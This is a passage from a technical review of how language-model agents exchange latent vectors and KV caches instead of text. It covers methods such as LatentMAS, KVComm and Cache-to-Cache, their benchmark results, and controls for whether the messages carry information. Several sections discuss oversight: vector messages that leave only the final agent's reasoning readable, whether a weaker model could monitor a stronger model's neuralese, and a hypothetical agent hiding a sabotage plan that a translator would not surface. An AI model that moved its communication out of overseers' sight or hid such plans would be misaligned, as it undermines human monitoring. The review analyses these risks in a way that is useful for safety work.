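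The system from Hardalov and colleagues is the closest of those described here to a large shared bank. It holds hundreds of cartridges covering more than a million tokens, and a search step picks the relevant ones for each question. The system matched or beat ordinary text retrieval while using a third to a quarter as many prompt tokens. But one central training process writes all the cartridges, and the model that answers questions only reads them. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, agents write to the bank as they work, and other agents use the new entries immediately.

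## How do copies of one model exchange latent messages?

In *AI 2027*, the agents that share vectors are copies of one model, which is the easiest case for latent messages. The copies have identical weights, so a vector that one produces will have the same effect inside another. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) points out that copies can use each other's KV caches directly, while different models generally need to translate them.

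Outside researchers can test latent messages only on models with published weights, because the tests require access to the model's internal states. An AI company has this access for all of its own models.

### What to send and where it goes

Liu sorts 18 works on latent communication by three design choices: which vectors the sender sends, which part of the receiver they line up with, and how the receiver combines them with its own. The sender usually sends embeddings, hidden states or a KV cache. For copies of one model, lining up the vectors with the receiver mostly means choosing layers.

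An early method from 2023, CIPHER, used embeddings. At each step, the sender calculates a probability for every token in the vocabulary, as usual. Instead of picking one token, it sends the average of all their embeddings, weighted by probability:

$$\bar{e} = \sum_i p_i E_i$$

If the sender assigns 60% probability to "halve" as the next word and 40% to "double", the receiver gets a 60/40 blend of the two embeddings, which enters at its bottom layer like any other input. A text message would contain only one of the words. But the sender still generates its message one step at a time, so sending blends saves little computation.

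In Ramesh and Li's 2025 method, the sender reads its text and passes on the hidden state of the last token at a chosen middle layer, without generating any tokens. The receiver replaces the hidden state of its own last token at the same layer with the sender's, or combines the two. Liu cites gains of up to 27% over communicating in text.

In *KVComm*, Shi, Chiesa and colleagues (2025) argue that this damages the receiver's most important vector. They removed or kept the hidden states of single tokens in Llama-3.1-8B while it answered exam questions, and found that the last token mattered most in the later layers. They also tried prepending the hidden states of all the sender's tokens to the receiver's. This worked when the states came from early layers and were inserted at early layers, but the receiver then still had to do nearly all the processing. Performance dropped sharply when the states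 were inserted at later layers.

Sending a KV cache avoids both problems. The receiver puts the sender's keys and values in front of its own at each layer and leaves its own hidden states unchanged. Attention then determines how much the receiver takes from the sender.

### LatentMAS, step by step

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, describes LatentMAS, which combines this kind of cache transfer with latent reasoning. In its basic form, four copies of a model work in a chain as planner, critic, refiner and solver. Each copy gets the question in text, along with its own instructions.

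The planner reads its instructions and the question, then reasons by feeding its top hidden state back in as the next input, as Coconut does. Coconut had to train the model for this, because top-layer vectors look quite different from the embeddings that the bottom layer normally receives. LatentMAS needs no training. It multiplies each hidden state *h* by a fixed matrix, *W*<sub>a</sub>, before feeding it back:

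$$e_{t+1} = h_t W_a, \qquad W_a = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(U^{\top} U + \lambda I\right)^{-1} U^{\top} E$$

*E* is the embedding table, and *U* is the table the model uses at its output to score each token. *β* adjusts the scale, and *λ* is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. The formula treats a hidden state as a blend of token vectors from *U* and finds roughly the same blend of token vectors from *E*. In some models, *E* and *U* are the same table, so *W*<sub>a</sub> does little more than change the vector's length.

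Zou and colleagues report that the matrix raised accuracy by 2.3% to 5.3% on three tests, though *On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS* found no significant loss without it.

After a set number of latent steps, the planner passes its KV cache to the critic. The critic puts this cache in front of its own, reads its instructions, takes its own latent steps and passes everything on. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), a follow-up paper, splits the message from agent *i* into three parts:

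$$\mathcal{M}_i = \mathcal{M}_{i-1} \oplus \mathcal{M}_{i,\text{prefill}} \oplus \mathcal{M}_{i,\text{reasoning}}$$

The first part is the cache the agent inherited, the second comes from reading its own prompt, and the third comes from its latent steps. The symbol ⊕ means the agent joins them end to end. Only the solver writes text.

### One question, two agents

A shorter chain, with only a planner and a solver, shows what happens to a question. The question here is adapted from an example that Zou and colleagues discuss. In the first six hours of a day, 30 bees leave a hive. In the next six hours, half that number return. Then twice as many bees leave as in the first period. In the last six hours, every bee that is still out comes back. How many bees return in the last six hours?

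Suppose the planner's instructions and the question take up 200 tokens. The planner processes them in parallel, which puts 200 entries in its cache at every layer. It then multiplies its top hidden state at position 200 by *W*<sub>a</sub> and uses the result as the input at position 201, instead of using that state to choose the first word of a written plan, as it normally would. After 40 such steps, the planner has 240 cache entries per layer and has generated no text.

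The solver loads these entries, then processes its own instructions and the question at positions 241 to 420. At every layer, its tokens can attend to the planner's entries as well as to one another. It then writes that 15 of the first 30 bees are still out and another 60 left later, so 75 return.

Suppose that at the twelfth latent step, the planner's top layer worked out that 15 bees from the first group were still out. The solver couldn't read this output directly, because a top layer's output never enters the cache. But the planner feeds the output back in at the thirteenth step, where it can influence the keys and values at every layer. The latent step serves the same purpose as writing "15" in a chain of thought, and the cache carries the result to the solver.

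Writing a 150-token plan would have taken the planner 150 steps instead of 40, and the solver would have had to read the plan. But the latent message takes up 30 MiB, at 128 KiB per entry, while the plan would have taken up a few hundred bytes.

In the original experiment, with all four agents and Qwen3-14B, the text team answered 15 after its refiner interpreted the question as excluding the 60 bees that left later. The latent team answered 75, and its solver wrote that it was following "the refiner's plan", although the refiner had written nothing. The solver may have recovered a plan from the cache, but it could also have picked up the phrase from the refiner's instructions, which were in the cache too and mention a refined plan.

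Zou and colleagues call the transfer lossless and prove that the receiver's output is the same as if it had processed the sender's inputs itself. This follows because a model's inputs determine its cache. The proof doesn't show that the latent steps contain a better plan than the sender would have written. The receiver already has the question, so any benefit has to come from the sender's extra computation.

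They also calculate how much a latent step could contain. They assume that a hidden state is built from *d* independent features, each of them positive, negative or absent, which allows 3<sup>*d*</sup> different states. To express *m* latent steps in a vocabulary of *V* tokens, a text would then need at least

$$m' \geq \frac{d \, m \log 3}{\log V}$$

tokens. For Qwen3-8B, this comes to about 377 tokens per step, or 6,500 bits. Kuratov and colleagues stored about 4,870 bits in a vector of the same length, but only by tuning it for that purpose, and a latent step in LatentMAS is whatever the model happens to produce.

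### Does the latent team do better?

Zou and colleagues tested LatentMAS on nine benchmarks in maths, science, medicine, common sense and coding. They used Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and two smaller Llama 3 models on some of the tests. They compared the latent team with a single model and with a team that had the same roles but communicated in text. The table gives some results for the chain of four Qwen3-14B agents. Each cell lists the scores of the single model, the text team and the latent team, in that order.

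| Test | Accuracy (%) | Tokens written | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 83.7 / 93.8 / 95.2 | 1,118 / 3,324 / 644 | 536 / 3,729 / 1,952 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 64.7 / 80.3 / 80.7 | 1,746 / 3,444 / 1,841 | 1,360 / 4,142 / 1,420 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 76.8 / 81.1 / 86.5 | 2,366 / 5,934 / 2,042 | 1,084 / 4,062 / 1,285 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 48.5 / 51.5 / 52.0 | 5,547 / 12,676 / 5,454 | 1,043 / 9,714 / 1,475 |
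| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 56.7 / 60.0 / 63.3 | 11,298 / 44,618 / 11,402 | 1,040 / 5,184 / 1,473 |

On average, the latent chain was 4 times as fast as the text team and wrote 70.8% fewer tokens. In a second arrangement, a maths agent, a science agent and a coding agent each worked on the question and a fourth agent combined their results. The latent team in this arrangement was 4.3 times as fast as the text team and wrote 83.7% fewer tokens. The single model was still faster than the latent team on all five tests in the table.

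The accuracy gains over a text team are much smaller than the abstract's "up to 14.6% higher accuracy", which is the chain's average gain over a single model. The reported average gain over the text team is 2.8% for the chain and 4.6% for the team of specialists. Averaging the accuracy figures across the 24 comparisons with Qwen3 models for each arrangement gives a gain of about 1.5 percentage points for the chain and 0.8 for the specialists, and the specialists' figure is hard to reconcile with the reported 4.6%. Some of the larger differences also come from very small tests. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the latent team's lead over the text team in the table is one problem.

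The token savings come from three of the four agents, which stop writing text. The last agent, the solver, still writes out its reasoning, and on AIME 2025 it wrote about as many tokens as the single model did. People can therefore read the solver's full chain of thought but nothing from the other three agents.

Zou and colleagues also tested each half of their method separately with Qwen3-8B. When the agents reasoned in vectors but passed on text, accuracy on GSM8K fell from the full method's 93.8% to 85.5%, though each message contained only the last 128 tokens the sender decoded. When the agents reasoned in text but passed on their caches, accuracy fell to 90.1%. This is odd because agents that used text for both scored 92.3%, and the cache of a written plan should be at least as useful as the plan. The same thing happened on MedQA and on MBPP+, a coding test.

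With Qwen3-14B, accuracy on three tests rose as each agent took more latent steps, peaked at around 40 to 80 steps, then levelled off or fell.

### Sending less of the cache

The message in LatentMAS gets longer with every agent, because each one adds to the cache it inherited. Li, An and Du (2026), in *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay*, removed most of it. Their method sends all of the sender's latent steps but only some of the entries from its prompt. To choose them, it adds up how much attention the latent steps paid to each position *j* in the prompt,

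$$A_j = \sum_t a_{t,j}$$

and keeps the positions with the highest totals. In one version, each attention head (one of several parallel attention calculations in a layer) makes its own selection. In the other, all the heads in a layer share one.

Deleting so many entries can lose information that was spread thinly across them, so Li and colleagues put some of it back. Suppose all the kept values in a layer point along (1, 0), and a deleted value was (3, 2). The receiver can already get something like the (3, 0) part from the kept entries, so only (0, 2) is missing. The method computes this missing part for every deleted entry, takes an average weighted by attention, and reduces the average to its main directions. It then adds the result to every kept value, more strongly when the deleted entries had received more attention.

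With Qwen3-4B, the method kept between 9.9% and 20.2% of the prompt entries. About 100 entries remained across the whole chain in every case, so the percentage varied with prompt length. Averaged over nine benchmarks, the version with separate selections scored 65.2%, compared with 65.4% for the full cache. But accuracy fell from 39.3% to 34.0% on GPQA and rose from 48.9% to 52.2% on AIME 2024. The full cache did best on tests where the prompt contains facts that the agents need. Li and colleagues suggest that the extra entries may be a distraction on coding tests.

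They also tried sending the latent steps with almost none of the prompt. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 89.0% to 82.2%, even though the receiver had the question in text. The entries from the sender's prompt evidently helped a good deal there, perhaps by giving the receiver a second reading of the question. On MBPP+, however, the latent steps alone scored 61.7%, compared with 58.2% for the full cache.

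These comparisons come from a single set of runs. The full-cache version, built on the official LatentMAS code, scored below the original results on five of the six benchmarks that both teams ran with Qwen3-4B. On MBPP+, it scored 58.2%, while Zou and colleagues reported 73.5% for LatentMAS and 63.5% for the single model. The reason for the lower scores isn't clear.

Compression reduced the traffic for prompt entries by a factor of 4.7 but saved no time. All the agents ran in one process on one machine, so handing over the cache took almost no time with or without compression, and the compressed runs took slightly longer. As with a saved cache, a latent message is worth sending only if it saves more time than it takes to transfer, and Liu also counts the time needed to convert the vectors and insert them into the receiver. Compression therefore helps most when the agents run on separate machines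 with a slow link between them.

### When only the sender has read the document

In LatentMAS every agent has the question, but agents often need to pass on something the receiver hasn't seen. Shi and colleagues designed KVComm for this case. The sender has a document and the receiver has a question about it. The sender reads the document once, without generating anything, and passes on the resulting keys and values from selected layers. The receiver can attend to the document only at those layers.

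To select the layers, KVComm gives each layer *l* a score:

$$S^l = \alpha S_a^l + (1 - \alpha) \exp\left(-\frac{(l - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

*S*<sub>a</sub> measures how strongly the question's tokens attend to the document at that layer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second term favours layers near a chosen depth *μ*, because earlier research suggested that middle layers hold the most general information about meaning. *σ* sets how quickly this preference fades with distance from *μ*, and *α* sets the balance between the two terms. The method selects the layers with the highest scores. One example is enough to choose the layers for a pair of models and a type of task, and every later message uses the same layers.

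Shi and colleagues tested KVComm on eight datasets, using pairs of models that were either copies of one model or fine-tuned from the same base model. When the sender shared data from as few as 30% of its layers, the receiver did about as well as a model that had both the document and the question in text. In a 32-layer model, sharing about 10 layers instead of all 32 would shrink the message from 128 to 40 KiB per token.

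KVComm did much better than text messages on most of the datasets, but the comparison puts text at a disadvantage. The sender doesn't know the question, so it can't tell which parts of a long document to mention. Sending a cache avoids this problem because the receiver can search the whole document once it has the question. Forwarding the document as text would also avoid it, and KVComm only roughly matched an equivalent setup. KVComm therefore mainly saves the receiver from processing a document the sender has already read, and the results don't show that vectors convey something the text leaves out.

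KVComm reduces the number of layers in a message, and Li and colleagues reduce the number of positions. Liu cites a third method, Q-KVComm, which makes caches five to six times smaller by storing each number less precisely. If the three reductions multiplied, a message would shrink to roughly 1% of its original size. But each method also discards information, and those losses could multiply too.

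### Larger and more varied teams

A chain is convenient because each agent computes its cache with the earlier agents' entries already in place. If several agents instead work separately and send their caches to one receiver, the token positions in each cache start at 1. The keys normally encode these positions, so the receiver could confuse the order of the entries. *Agent Primitives* (2026) recalculates the positions so that the joined caches form one continuous sequence.

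*Agent Primitives* breaks teamwork into reusable units, such as reviewing an answer, voting on several answers, or making a plan and carrying it out. Agents within a unit exchange KV caches, and an organiser agent chooses which units to combine for each question. Liu reports that this method raised average accuracy by 12.0% to 16.5% over single agents. It used about a quarter to a third as many tokens as text-based teams and took only 1.3 to 1.6 times as long as one agent.

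A company might also want copies that specialise. It can do this cheaply by giving each copy a small add-on, called an adapter, that modifies the shared weights. The copies' caches then no longer match exactly. Liu describes a method called LRAgent, in which the copies share the part of the cache that comes from the common weights and store the adapters' contributions separately in compressed form. In *AI 2027*, different types of job have separate memory banks, and a method like LRAgent might let programming agents and other specialists share more of their memory.

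Agents can share caches and still leave readable messages. In RelayCaching, another method in the survey, the sender writes an ordinary text message, and the receiver reuses most of the cache that the sender built while writing it. This cut the wait for the receiver's first token by a factor of up to 4.7, and the text can still be checked. But the sender still has to write the message, so the method gives up the largest saving in LatentMAS.

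### Training the receiver to read hidden states

Interlat, presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL in 2026, uses training where LatentMAS uses a fixed formula. The sender generates a message as usual and keeps its top-layer hidden state for each token. It sends this sequence of vectors instead of the words, and the receiver feeds them into its first layer along with the embeddings of its own prompt. Supervised training teaches the receiver to use these vectors, which it would not otherwise receive as input.

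At 8 KiB per vector, a 200-token message takes up 1.6 MiB, compared with 25 MiB for a full KV cache. But the sender still has to generate all 200 tokens, so sending vectors doesn't save it any time. Interlat therefore learns to compress the message into a shorter sequence. Liu reports that Interlat runs up to 24 times as fast as text communication, with competitive accuracy.

This approach is closer to what OpenBrain would probably do, since a company that relied on latent messages could train its agents to use them well. Zou and colleagues suggest adapting the methods developers use to train text-based teams. Interlat's vectors begin as the hidden states behind an ordinary message, which keeps them tied to something the sender could have written. If a company instead rewarded sender and receiver together for finishing a task, the vectors could come to encode whatever helped the receiver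 most, with no written message behind them.

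## Can different models exchange latent messages?

The AI systems in *AI 2027* include several different models. Agent-3 has to check Agent-4's work, and in the slowdown ending Safer-2 reads the thoughts of the more advanced Safer-3. A new model may also have to use vectors that an older one stored in a memory bank. In each case one model has to interpret another's vectors, which usually requires a translator between them.

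### Why vectors don't carry over

The most obvious obstacle is that different models' caches can have different shapes. GPT-Neo-1.3B, an older open model, has 24 layers and uses 2,048 numbers for a token's keys at each layer. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers and uses 256. The two models also have different tokenisers (the programs that cut text into tokens), so the fifth entry in one cache may cover different words from the fifth entry in the other. Many models mark a key's place in the text by rotating the key, and these models don't all use the same rate of rotation.

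Two models can match in all these respects and still use the numbers differently. Suppose model A represents a riverbank as (1, 0) and a bank that holds money as (0, 1), while model B learned the reverse. If A sends (1, 0), B accepts the vector without an error but interprets it as a bank that holds money. A translator would only have to swap the two numbers here. Translating between real models is harder because they have thousands of directions, and one model may represent distinctions that the other doesn't.

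Translation is easier within a family, meaning models of different sizes that one developer built to a similar design. *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* found that the caches of such models have a largely linear relationship, so a matrix fitted to a small sample of text can convert one into the other. It didn't test pairs from different families. *CacheBridge* (2026), which also converts caches within families, reports that the quality of the conversion varies between pairs of models, especially in conversations with several turns.

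### Cache-to-Cache

Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained a translator that also works between model families. They first tested whether a richer cache would help a model at all. They put worked examples before a question, let the model read both, then deleted the examples' cache entries. The model scored 62.3%, compared with 58.4% without the examples and 63.4% with their entries kept. The question's own entries evidently held most of the examples' benefit, so a better cache could help without being longer.

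In their method, usually called C2C, both models read the same question. For each of the receiver's tokens, C2C finds the sender's token that covers the most of the same text. It pairs the layers from the top down, last with last. A small network then takes both models' keys at each pair of layers and projects them into an update of the right shape for the receiver. The values get the same treatment. If *R*<sub>*n*</sub> is the receiver's cache at layer *n* and Δ<sub>*n*</sub> is the update, the new cache is

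$$R'_n = R_n + g_n(\alpha_n \odot \Delta_n)$$

where *α*<sub>*n*</sub> sets the strength of the update for each attention head, depending on the input. The gate *g*<sub>*n*</sub> is either 0 or 1 and switches the whole layer's update off or on. Fu and colleagues added the gates because enriching some layers had helped in their early experiments, while enriching others had made the answers worse.

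Both language models stay frozen while the translator learns from 500,000 examples to help the receiver predict the right response. Fu and colleagues tested pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the version presented at ICLR 2026, they report that C2C's average accuracy was 6.4% to 14.2% higher than that of the individual models and about 3.1% to 5.4% higher than with text messages. C2C was also 2.5 times as fast as text on average. With two of the smallest models, a text exchange took 1,596 milliseconds. C2C took 445, mainly because the sender didn't have to write an 80-token message.

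Since both models have the question, C2C passes on the sender's reading of it and no new facts. *See What I See, Know What I Think* later tested C2C with the question hidden from the receiver, which it wasn't designed for, and it scored between 0% and 3% on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. Even when the receiver could see the question, it did worse on MATH-500 with C2C than alone in all seven pairs tested. The receiver wrote much shorter answers with C2C, which may explain the lower scores, since Fu and colleagues had evaluated C2C on multiple-choice tests with short answers.

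### Smaller translators, and agents with different documents

For two models with 1.1 billion parameters between them, C2C's translator has 478 million parameters and takes up 956 MB. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) cut this to 19.4 million parameters, or 39 MB, by translating keys and values together, since a model computes both from the same hidden state, and by compressing them through a bottleneck of 128 numbers. They then kept the translator in only the nine layers that mattered most, which cut it to 13 MB. On four multiple-choice tests, the 13 MB version averaged 31.3%, compared with 29.1% for C2C and 23.6% for the receiver alone.

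Agents often have different documents, so they have no matching tokens to pair. An extension called LCF-X therefore condenses the sender's cache into a single key and value for each attention head, and makes this summary available to every position in the receiver's cache. Rossi and colleagues tested it on questions that needed one paragraph from each agent. LCF-X got 25.3% exactly right, compared with 20.5% for the best text version, and finished in 94 milliseconds instead of 502. But both agents were copies of Qwen3-0.6B, so this result doesn't show transfer between different models. LCF-X also beat a copy that read all the paragraphs itself (16.8%), though only LCF-X had been trained on questions of this kind.

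Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested different models with different documents in *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models*. They point out that LCF-X creates its summary without taking into account what the receiver already has. Their translator, XKV, pools both models' caches into a joint memory with one vector for each of the receiver's layers. XKV then retrieves a separate correction from that memory for each position in the receiver's cache. It also learns which of the sender's layers correspond to which of the receiver's. XKV has about 4.6 million parameters and takes 6 milliseconds to run.

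The tests covered every ordered pair of Qwen3-0.6B, Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, including each model with itself. Over five sets of questions, XKV averaged 52.4, compared with 49.8 for a version of LCF-X adapted to mixed pairs and 48.9 for text. For the six pairs from different families, XKV averaged 52.5 and text averaged 49.1, so crossing families made almost no difference to XKV's average.

The scores hardly depended on the sender. With Llama receiving, XKV averaged between 62.0 and 62.7 whichever model had sent the message, and with Gemma receiving, it averaged between 43.0 and 43.2. All three senders may pass on the evidence equally well, or the translator may be teaching the receiver how to do the task, with the message adding less than it seems. The main results don't include a run with an irrelevant message, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

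### Sending the whole cache

*See What I See, Know What I Think* studies a harder case, where the receiver hasn't seen the question. The researchers first measured how much of the sender's cache the receiver needs, using two copies of Qwen3-4B. The cache has 288 parts, one for each key-value head in each layer. When both copies had the question, sending 10 parts gave 88% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 92% for the full cache. When only the sender had it, accuracy was still low with 150 parts and reached 83% with 250.

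Their translator therefore converts the cache densely, across all the receiver's layers. It undoes the rotation that marks each key's position, passes each part through its own small network, and applies the receiver's rotation. In the first stage of training, both models read the same text and the translator learns to turn the sender's cache into the one the receiver would have computed. In the second stage, it learns to make the receiver write correct solutions, with the question hidden from the receiver half the time. For a Qwen3-4B receiver, the networks have about 300 million parameters in total. A message is 27 to 30 MB, roughly 8,000 times the size of the text version.

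When the receiver couldn't see the question, pairs of Qwen3 models scored 82% to 91% on GSM8K using latent messages. They scored 19% to 57% using text messages, but that was a poor baseline. With text, they did about as well as guessing on the multiple-choice tests, so the messages must have left out things the receiver needed, such as the answer options, which forwarding the question would have supplied.

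The test between model families used Mistral-7B as the sender and Qwen3-4B as the receiver. With the question hidden, the translated cache beat text by 2 to 20 percentage points on the three kinds of task the translator was trained on. On three other tests, it did worse than text by 2 to 11 points. The translator seems to have learned its training tasks better than it learned Mistral's vectors in general.

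*Prefill-Free Cross-Family KV Cache Transfer for Heterogeneous Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports a worse result for the dense method in a test where mixed groups of models discuss a decision over 15 rounds. The majority was right 27.7% of the time with text, 16.9% with a linear translator and 7.7% with the dense one. The translators were reimplementations that matched the two models' tokens by number. The original dense method matches tokens by where they end in the text, which matters when the tokenisers differ, so the test may understate its performance.

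### One translator for each pair

Each of these translators works in one direction between two particular models. A company with ten models would need 90 translators to connect every pair in both directions, and *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (2026) lists this as a drawback of C2C. A method that needed no training would avoid the problem, but the available ones work only in narrow cases. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) blends two models' caches with a fixed formula, which works only if the caches have the same shape.

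*StateBridge* takes the last 64 hidden states of a message the sender has written, rotates them to line up with the embeddings of the same words, and puts them in front of the receiver's prompt. It also shrinks them, because Qwen3-4B's top hidden states are about 140 times as long as its embeddings. Across four models from two families, it raised average scores by 2.4 to 2.9 points over the best alternative. But every agent in a team was a copy of the same model, and the paper leaves mixed teams to future work. Some later papers cite it as a method for communication between different models, though it hasn't been shown to work for that.

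### The missing-fact test

*Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (Deng, Liu and Zhu, 2026) proposes a design meant to avoid separate translators. Each agent publishes its internal state to a pool, and a receiver reads the pool the same way regardless of the sender. This is close to the shared memory bank in *AI 2027*.

Their test uses short passages, each with a question whose answer is at most four words. The sender reads the full passage. The receiver reads a copy with the answer blanked out, so it needs information from the sender to do well. Both models are Qwen2.5-1.5B, except in the last row of the table.

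| What the receiver has | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Only the blanked-out passage (the floor) | 18% |
| The full passage (the ceiling) | 66.5% |
| The full passage's cache, with each key replaced by the most similar other key | 0% |
| Its own cache plus the sender's, with no training | 55.5% |
| Its own cache plus the sender's, after training | 69.5% |
| The same, but with the answer blanked out for the sender too | 20% |
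| Its own cache plus one from GPT-Neo-1.3B, best version | 8% |

For the replacement test, Deng and colleagues collected 6,000 keys that the receiver had computed while reading other texts. They swapped each correct key for the most similar one in the collection. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.826, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The receiver got nothing right, which is worse than with no help. Moving the keys only halfway towards their replacements was nearly as bad. Replacing the keys also failed on six other models from three families, with up to 3 billion parameters.

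They attribute this to how attention uses keys. If the right entry scores 10 and a rival scores 9, attention gives the right entry 73% of the weight. If small errors in the keys lower the first score by one and raise the second by one, the right entry gets only 27%. The keys can still look very similar overall to the originals, but the model attends mostly to the wrong part of the text.

Adding the sender's cache avoids this because the receiver's own keys stay intact. After Deng and colleagues trained small adapters on the receiver's attention, the receiver scored 69.5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the ceiling. The adapters also helped it search a pool of eight senders, one of which had read the answer. It got 39.5% right with the adapters and 7% without them. But it could get about 23% right with no answer in the pool, so a good part of the 39.5% did not come from finding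 the answer there.

The results were different when Deng and colleagues replaced the receiver's hidden states at the blanked-out words with the sender's, without any training. At layer 12, this raised accuracy from 20% to 57%, compared with 74% for the full passage. (The 20% and 74% figures differ slightly from the earlier ones because this test used fewer questions.) Adding the sender's states to the receiver's worked less well than replacing them. Hidden states also tolerated much larger errors than keys did, probably because the next layer can use them without their first having to compete for attention.

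The paper compares two different measures when it describes overwriting as reaching the ceiling. Its figure of 74.2% counts only questions that the receiver gets right with the full passage, so the ceiling on that measure is 100%. The experimenters also supplied the exact positions of the missing words and chose the layer after trying several, which is help that a real agent wouldn't have.

None of the methods Deng and colleagues tried worked between model families. To connect GPT-Neo to Qwen, they used a fixed linear map for each layer, fitted on 40 examples. With GPT-Neo's translated cache added, Qwen scored below the 18% it got with no message, and training Qwen's adapters barely helped. Passing hidden states between the two models did no better than sending no message.

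The models are small, each experiment ran only once, and the positive results all come from one model family. The sender's cache also contains the answer word for word, so the receiver can sometimes copy it.

### Why trained translators do better

The cross-family failures are stronger evidence against that linear map than against translation in general. The Mistral-to-Qwen translator has a separate network for each part of the cache, and it trained for 30,000 steps on a pool of 500,000 examples before it began learning from the receiver's answers. XKV also learns from the receiver's answers. This kind of training penalises errors that change what the receiver reads, whereas a map fitted to make vectors look alike can leave those errors in. *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* found a similar pattern within families, where how closely the converted cache reproduced the output of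 attention predicted performance better than how closely it matched the cache itself.

In their cross-family test, Deng and colleagues trained only the receiver's own attention, on 200 examples, and kept the map from GPT-Neo fixed. If the map had already scrambled the fact, the receiver couldn't have recovered it.

How the translated vectors enter the receiver also matters. Deng and colleagues classify C2C as replacing the receiver's cache, but C2C adds a gated update to a cache the receiver computed itself. This is augmentation by their own definition, so C2C's success is consistent with their rule. XKV makes the same kind of addition.

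The dense translator is harder to reconcile with the rule against replacement. When the question is hidden, the receiver has no cache of its own for it and relies entirely on translated keys, yet Qwen3-4B scored 65% on GSM8K using Mistral's cache. The rule holds for the substitutes that Deng and colleagues tried, but a translator with much more training can apparently produce keys close enough for the receiver to use. The evidence so far indicates that models from different families can exchange latent messages if someone trains a translator for the pair, though the translator may not work far beyond the tasks it was trained on.

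### Could Agent-3 read Agent-4's vectors?

Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3, so the two might be expected to understand each other. Deng and colleagues tested a small version of this by training a receiver's adapters on its own caches, then giving it caches from other versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which have the same shape and tokeniser. The instruction-tuned version's caches had a cosine similarity of 0.9994 to the receiver's, and the receiver was as accurate with them as with its own (55%). Accuracy fell to 13% with the coding version's caches (similarity 0.9933) and to 10% with the maths version's (0.9810). Neither result was distinguishable from the receiver's accuracy when the pool contained no answer.

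Three versions of one small model can't establish how much models can diverge before they stop understanding each other's latent messages, but they suggest that a shared origin isn't enough to ensure understanding. By September 2027 in *AI 2027*, Agent-4 has probably changed far more than the coding version of Qwen had, so the scenario's claim that Agent-3 can't understand Agent-4's neuralese is plausible.

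However, OpenBrain would have the weights of both models, so it could train a translator. A translator can let a weaker model use a stronger one's vectors. With the dense translator, Qwen3-4B scored 91% on GSM8K using Qwen3-8B's cache, without seeing the questions. It scored 82% using Qwen3-14B's cache. The 14B model's greater capability may not explain the lower score, since pairs in which the 14B model was the receiver scored about the same.

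Using a message is easier than monitoring it. The first stage of the dense method's training depends on text that both models can read, because the receiver's own cache of that text is the target for the translation. If Agent-4 thinks in vectors and never writes the thought down, Agent-3 has no such cache. Training on Agent-3's answers doesn't need one, but it rewards the translator only for passing on what helps with the task. If Agent-4's message contained both a correct solution and a plan to sabotage the next experiment, the translator could pass on only the solution and still earn the full reward.

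## Do latent messages cause the reported gains?

A team of agents can score higher when its members exchange latent messages even if no useful information passes between them. The added vectors might help the receiver for some other reason, and the score alone can't show whether they do. In 2026, several research groups tested this by giving the receiver messages about a different question from the one it was answering, and some of the best-known gains hardly changed.

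### Other reasons a score can rise

One other possible explanation for the gains is extra computation. In LatentMAS, three agents read the question and take latent steps before the solver starts. A single model might benefit just as much from doing that extra work itself.

The receiver may also reach the answer without help, because every agent gets the full question on most benchmarks.

The vectors might improve scores regardless of their content. For instance, a trained translator can learn to push the receiver towards the style of answer that a test rewards. Unfamiliar vectors could also act as a regulariser, a mild disturbance that stops a model from relying too heavily on one pattern, such as always keeping its first answer.

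Finally, the latent team may have done better because the text team was poorly set up, as in the earlier experiments where the text messages left out the answer options or the sender wrote the messages without knowing the question.

### Swapping the message

Experimenters can separate most of these explanations by changing what the receiver gets and keeping everything else the same.

| What the receiver gets instead of the real message | What the comparison tests |
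|---|---|
| No message | Whether the message changes the score at all |
| The sender's message about another question | Whether the receiver uses content specific to this question |
| A message it made itself with equal computation | Whether a separate sender adds anything |
| Zeros or random numbers | Whether the receiver needs well-formed vectors |
| A message from a sender that lacks a needed fact | Whether the fact itself got through |

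The message about another question is especially useful because it is a real message in the right format. In an invented example, a receiver gets 120 of 200 questions right by itself and 140 right with the sender's messages. The experimenters then shuffle the messages so that each question comes with a message about a different one, and the receiver again gets 140 right.

Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, define two measures that capture the difference:

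$$G = A_M - A_R, \qquad P = A_M - A_D$$

*A*<sub>*M*</sub> is the receiver's accuracy with the right message, *A*<sub>*R*</sub> is its accuracy alone, and *A*<sub>*D*</sub> is its accuracy with a message about another question. The system gain is *G* = *A*<sub>*M*</sub> − *A*<sub>*R*</sub>, and the pairing gain is *P* = *A*<sub>*M*</sub> − *A*<sub>*D*</sub>. In the example, *G* is 70% − 60% = 10 percentage points and *P* is 70% − 70% = 0. The messages helped, but not because of anything they contained about the question, so replacing the sender with a stock of old messages would give the same score.

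A pairing gain of zero could mean that the channel carried nothing, or that the receiver didn't need what it carried. Experimenters can distinguish the two by using a task where the receiver needs a fact that only the sender has.

A positive pairing gain can mislead too, if wrong messages lower the receiver's score. Suppose the receiver scores 60% alone, 60% with the right message and 40% with a wrong one. The pairing gain is 20 points, even though the right message doesn't raise the score. The comparison therefore also needs the receiver's score without a message.

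### What the messages add in LatentMAS

In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) ran these tests on LatentMAS with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They compared the real message with no message, with messages about other questions of similar length, and with a message the receiver generated itself using the same amount of computation. The table splits the real message's total effect, in percentage points, into the part that a wrong message also produced and the part that required the right one.

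| Test | Model | Total effect | Also with a wrong message | Only with the right message |
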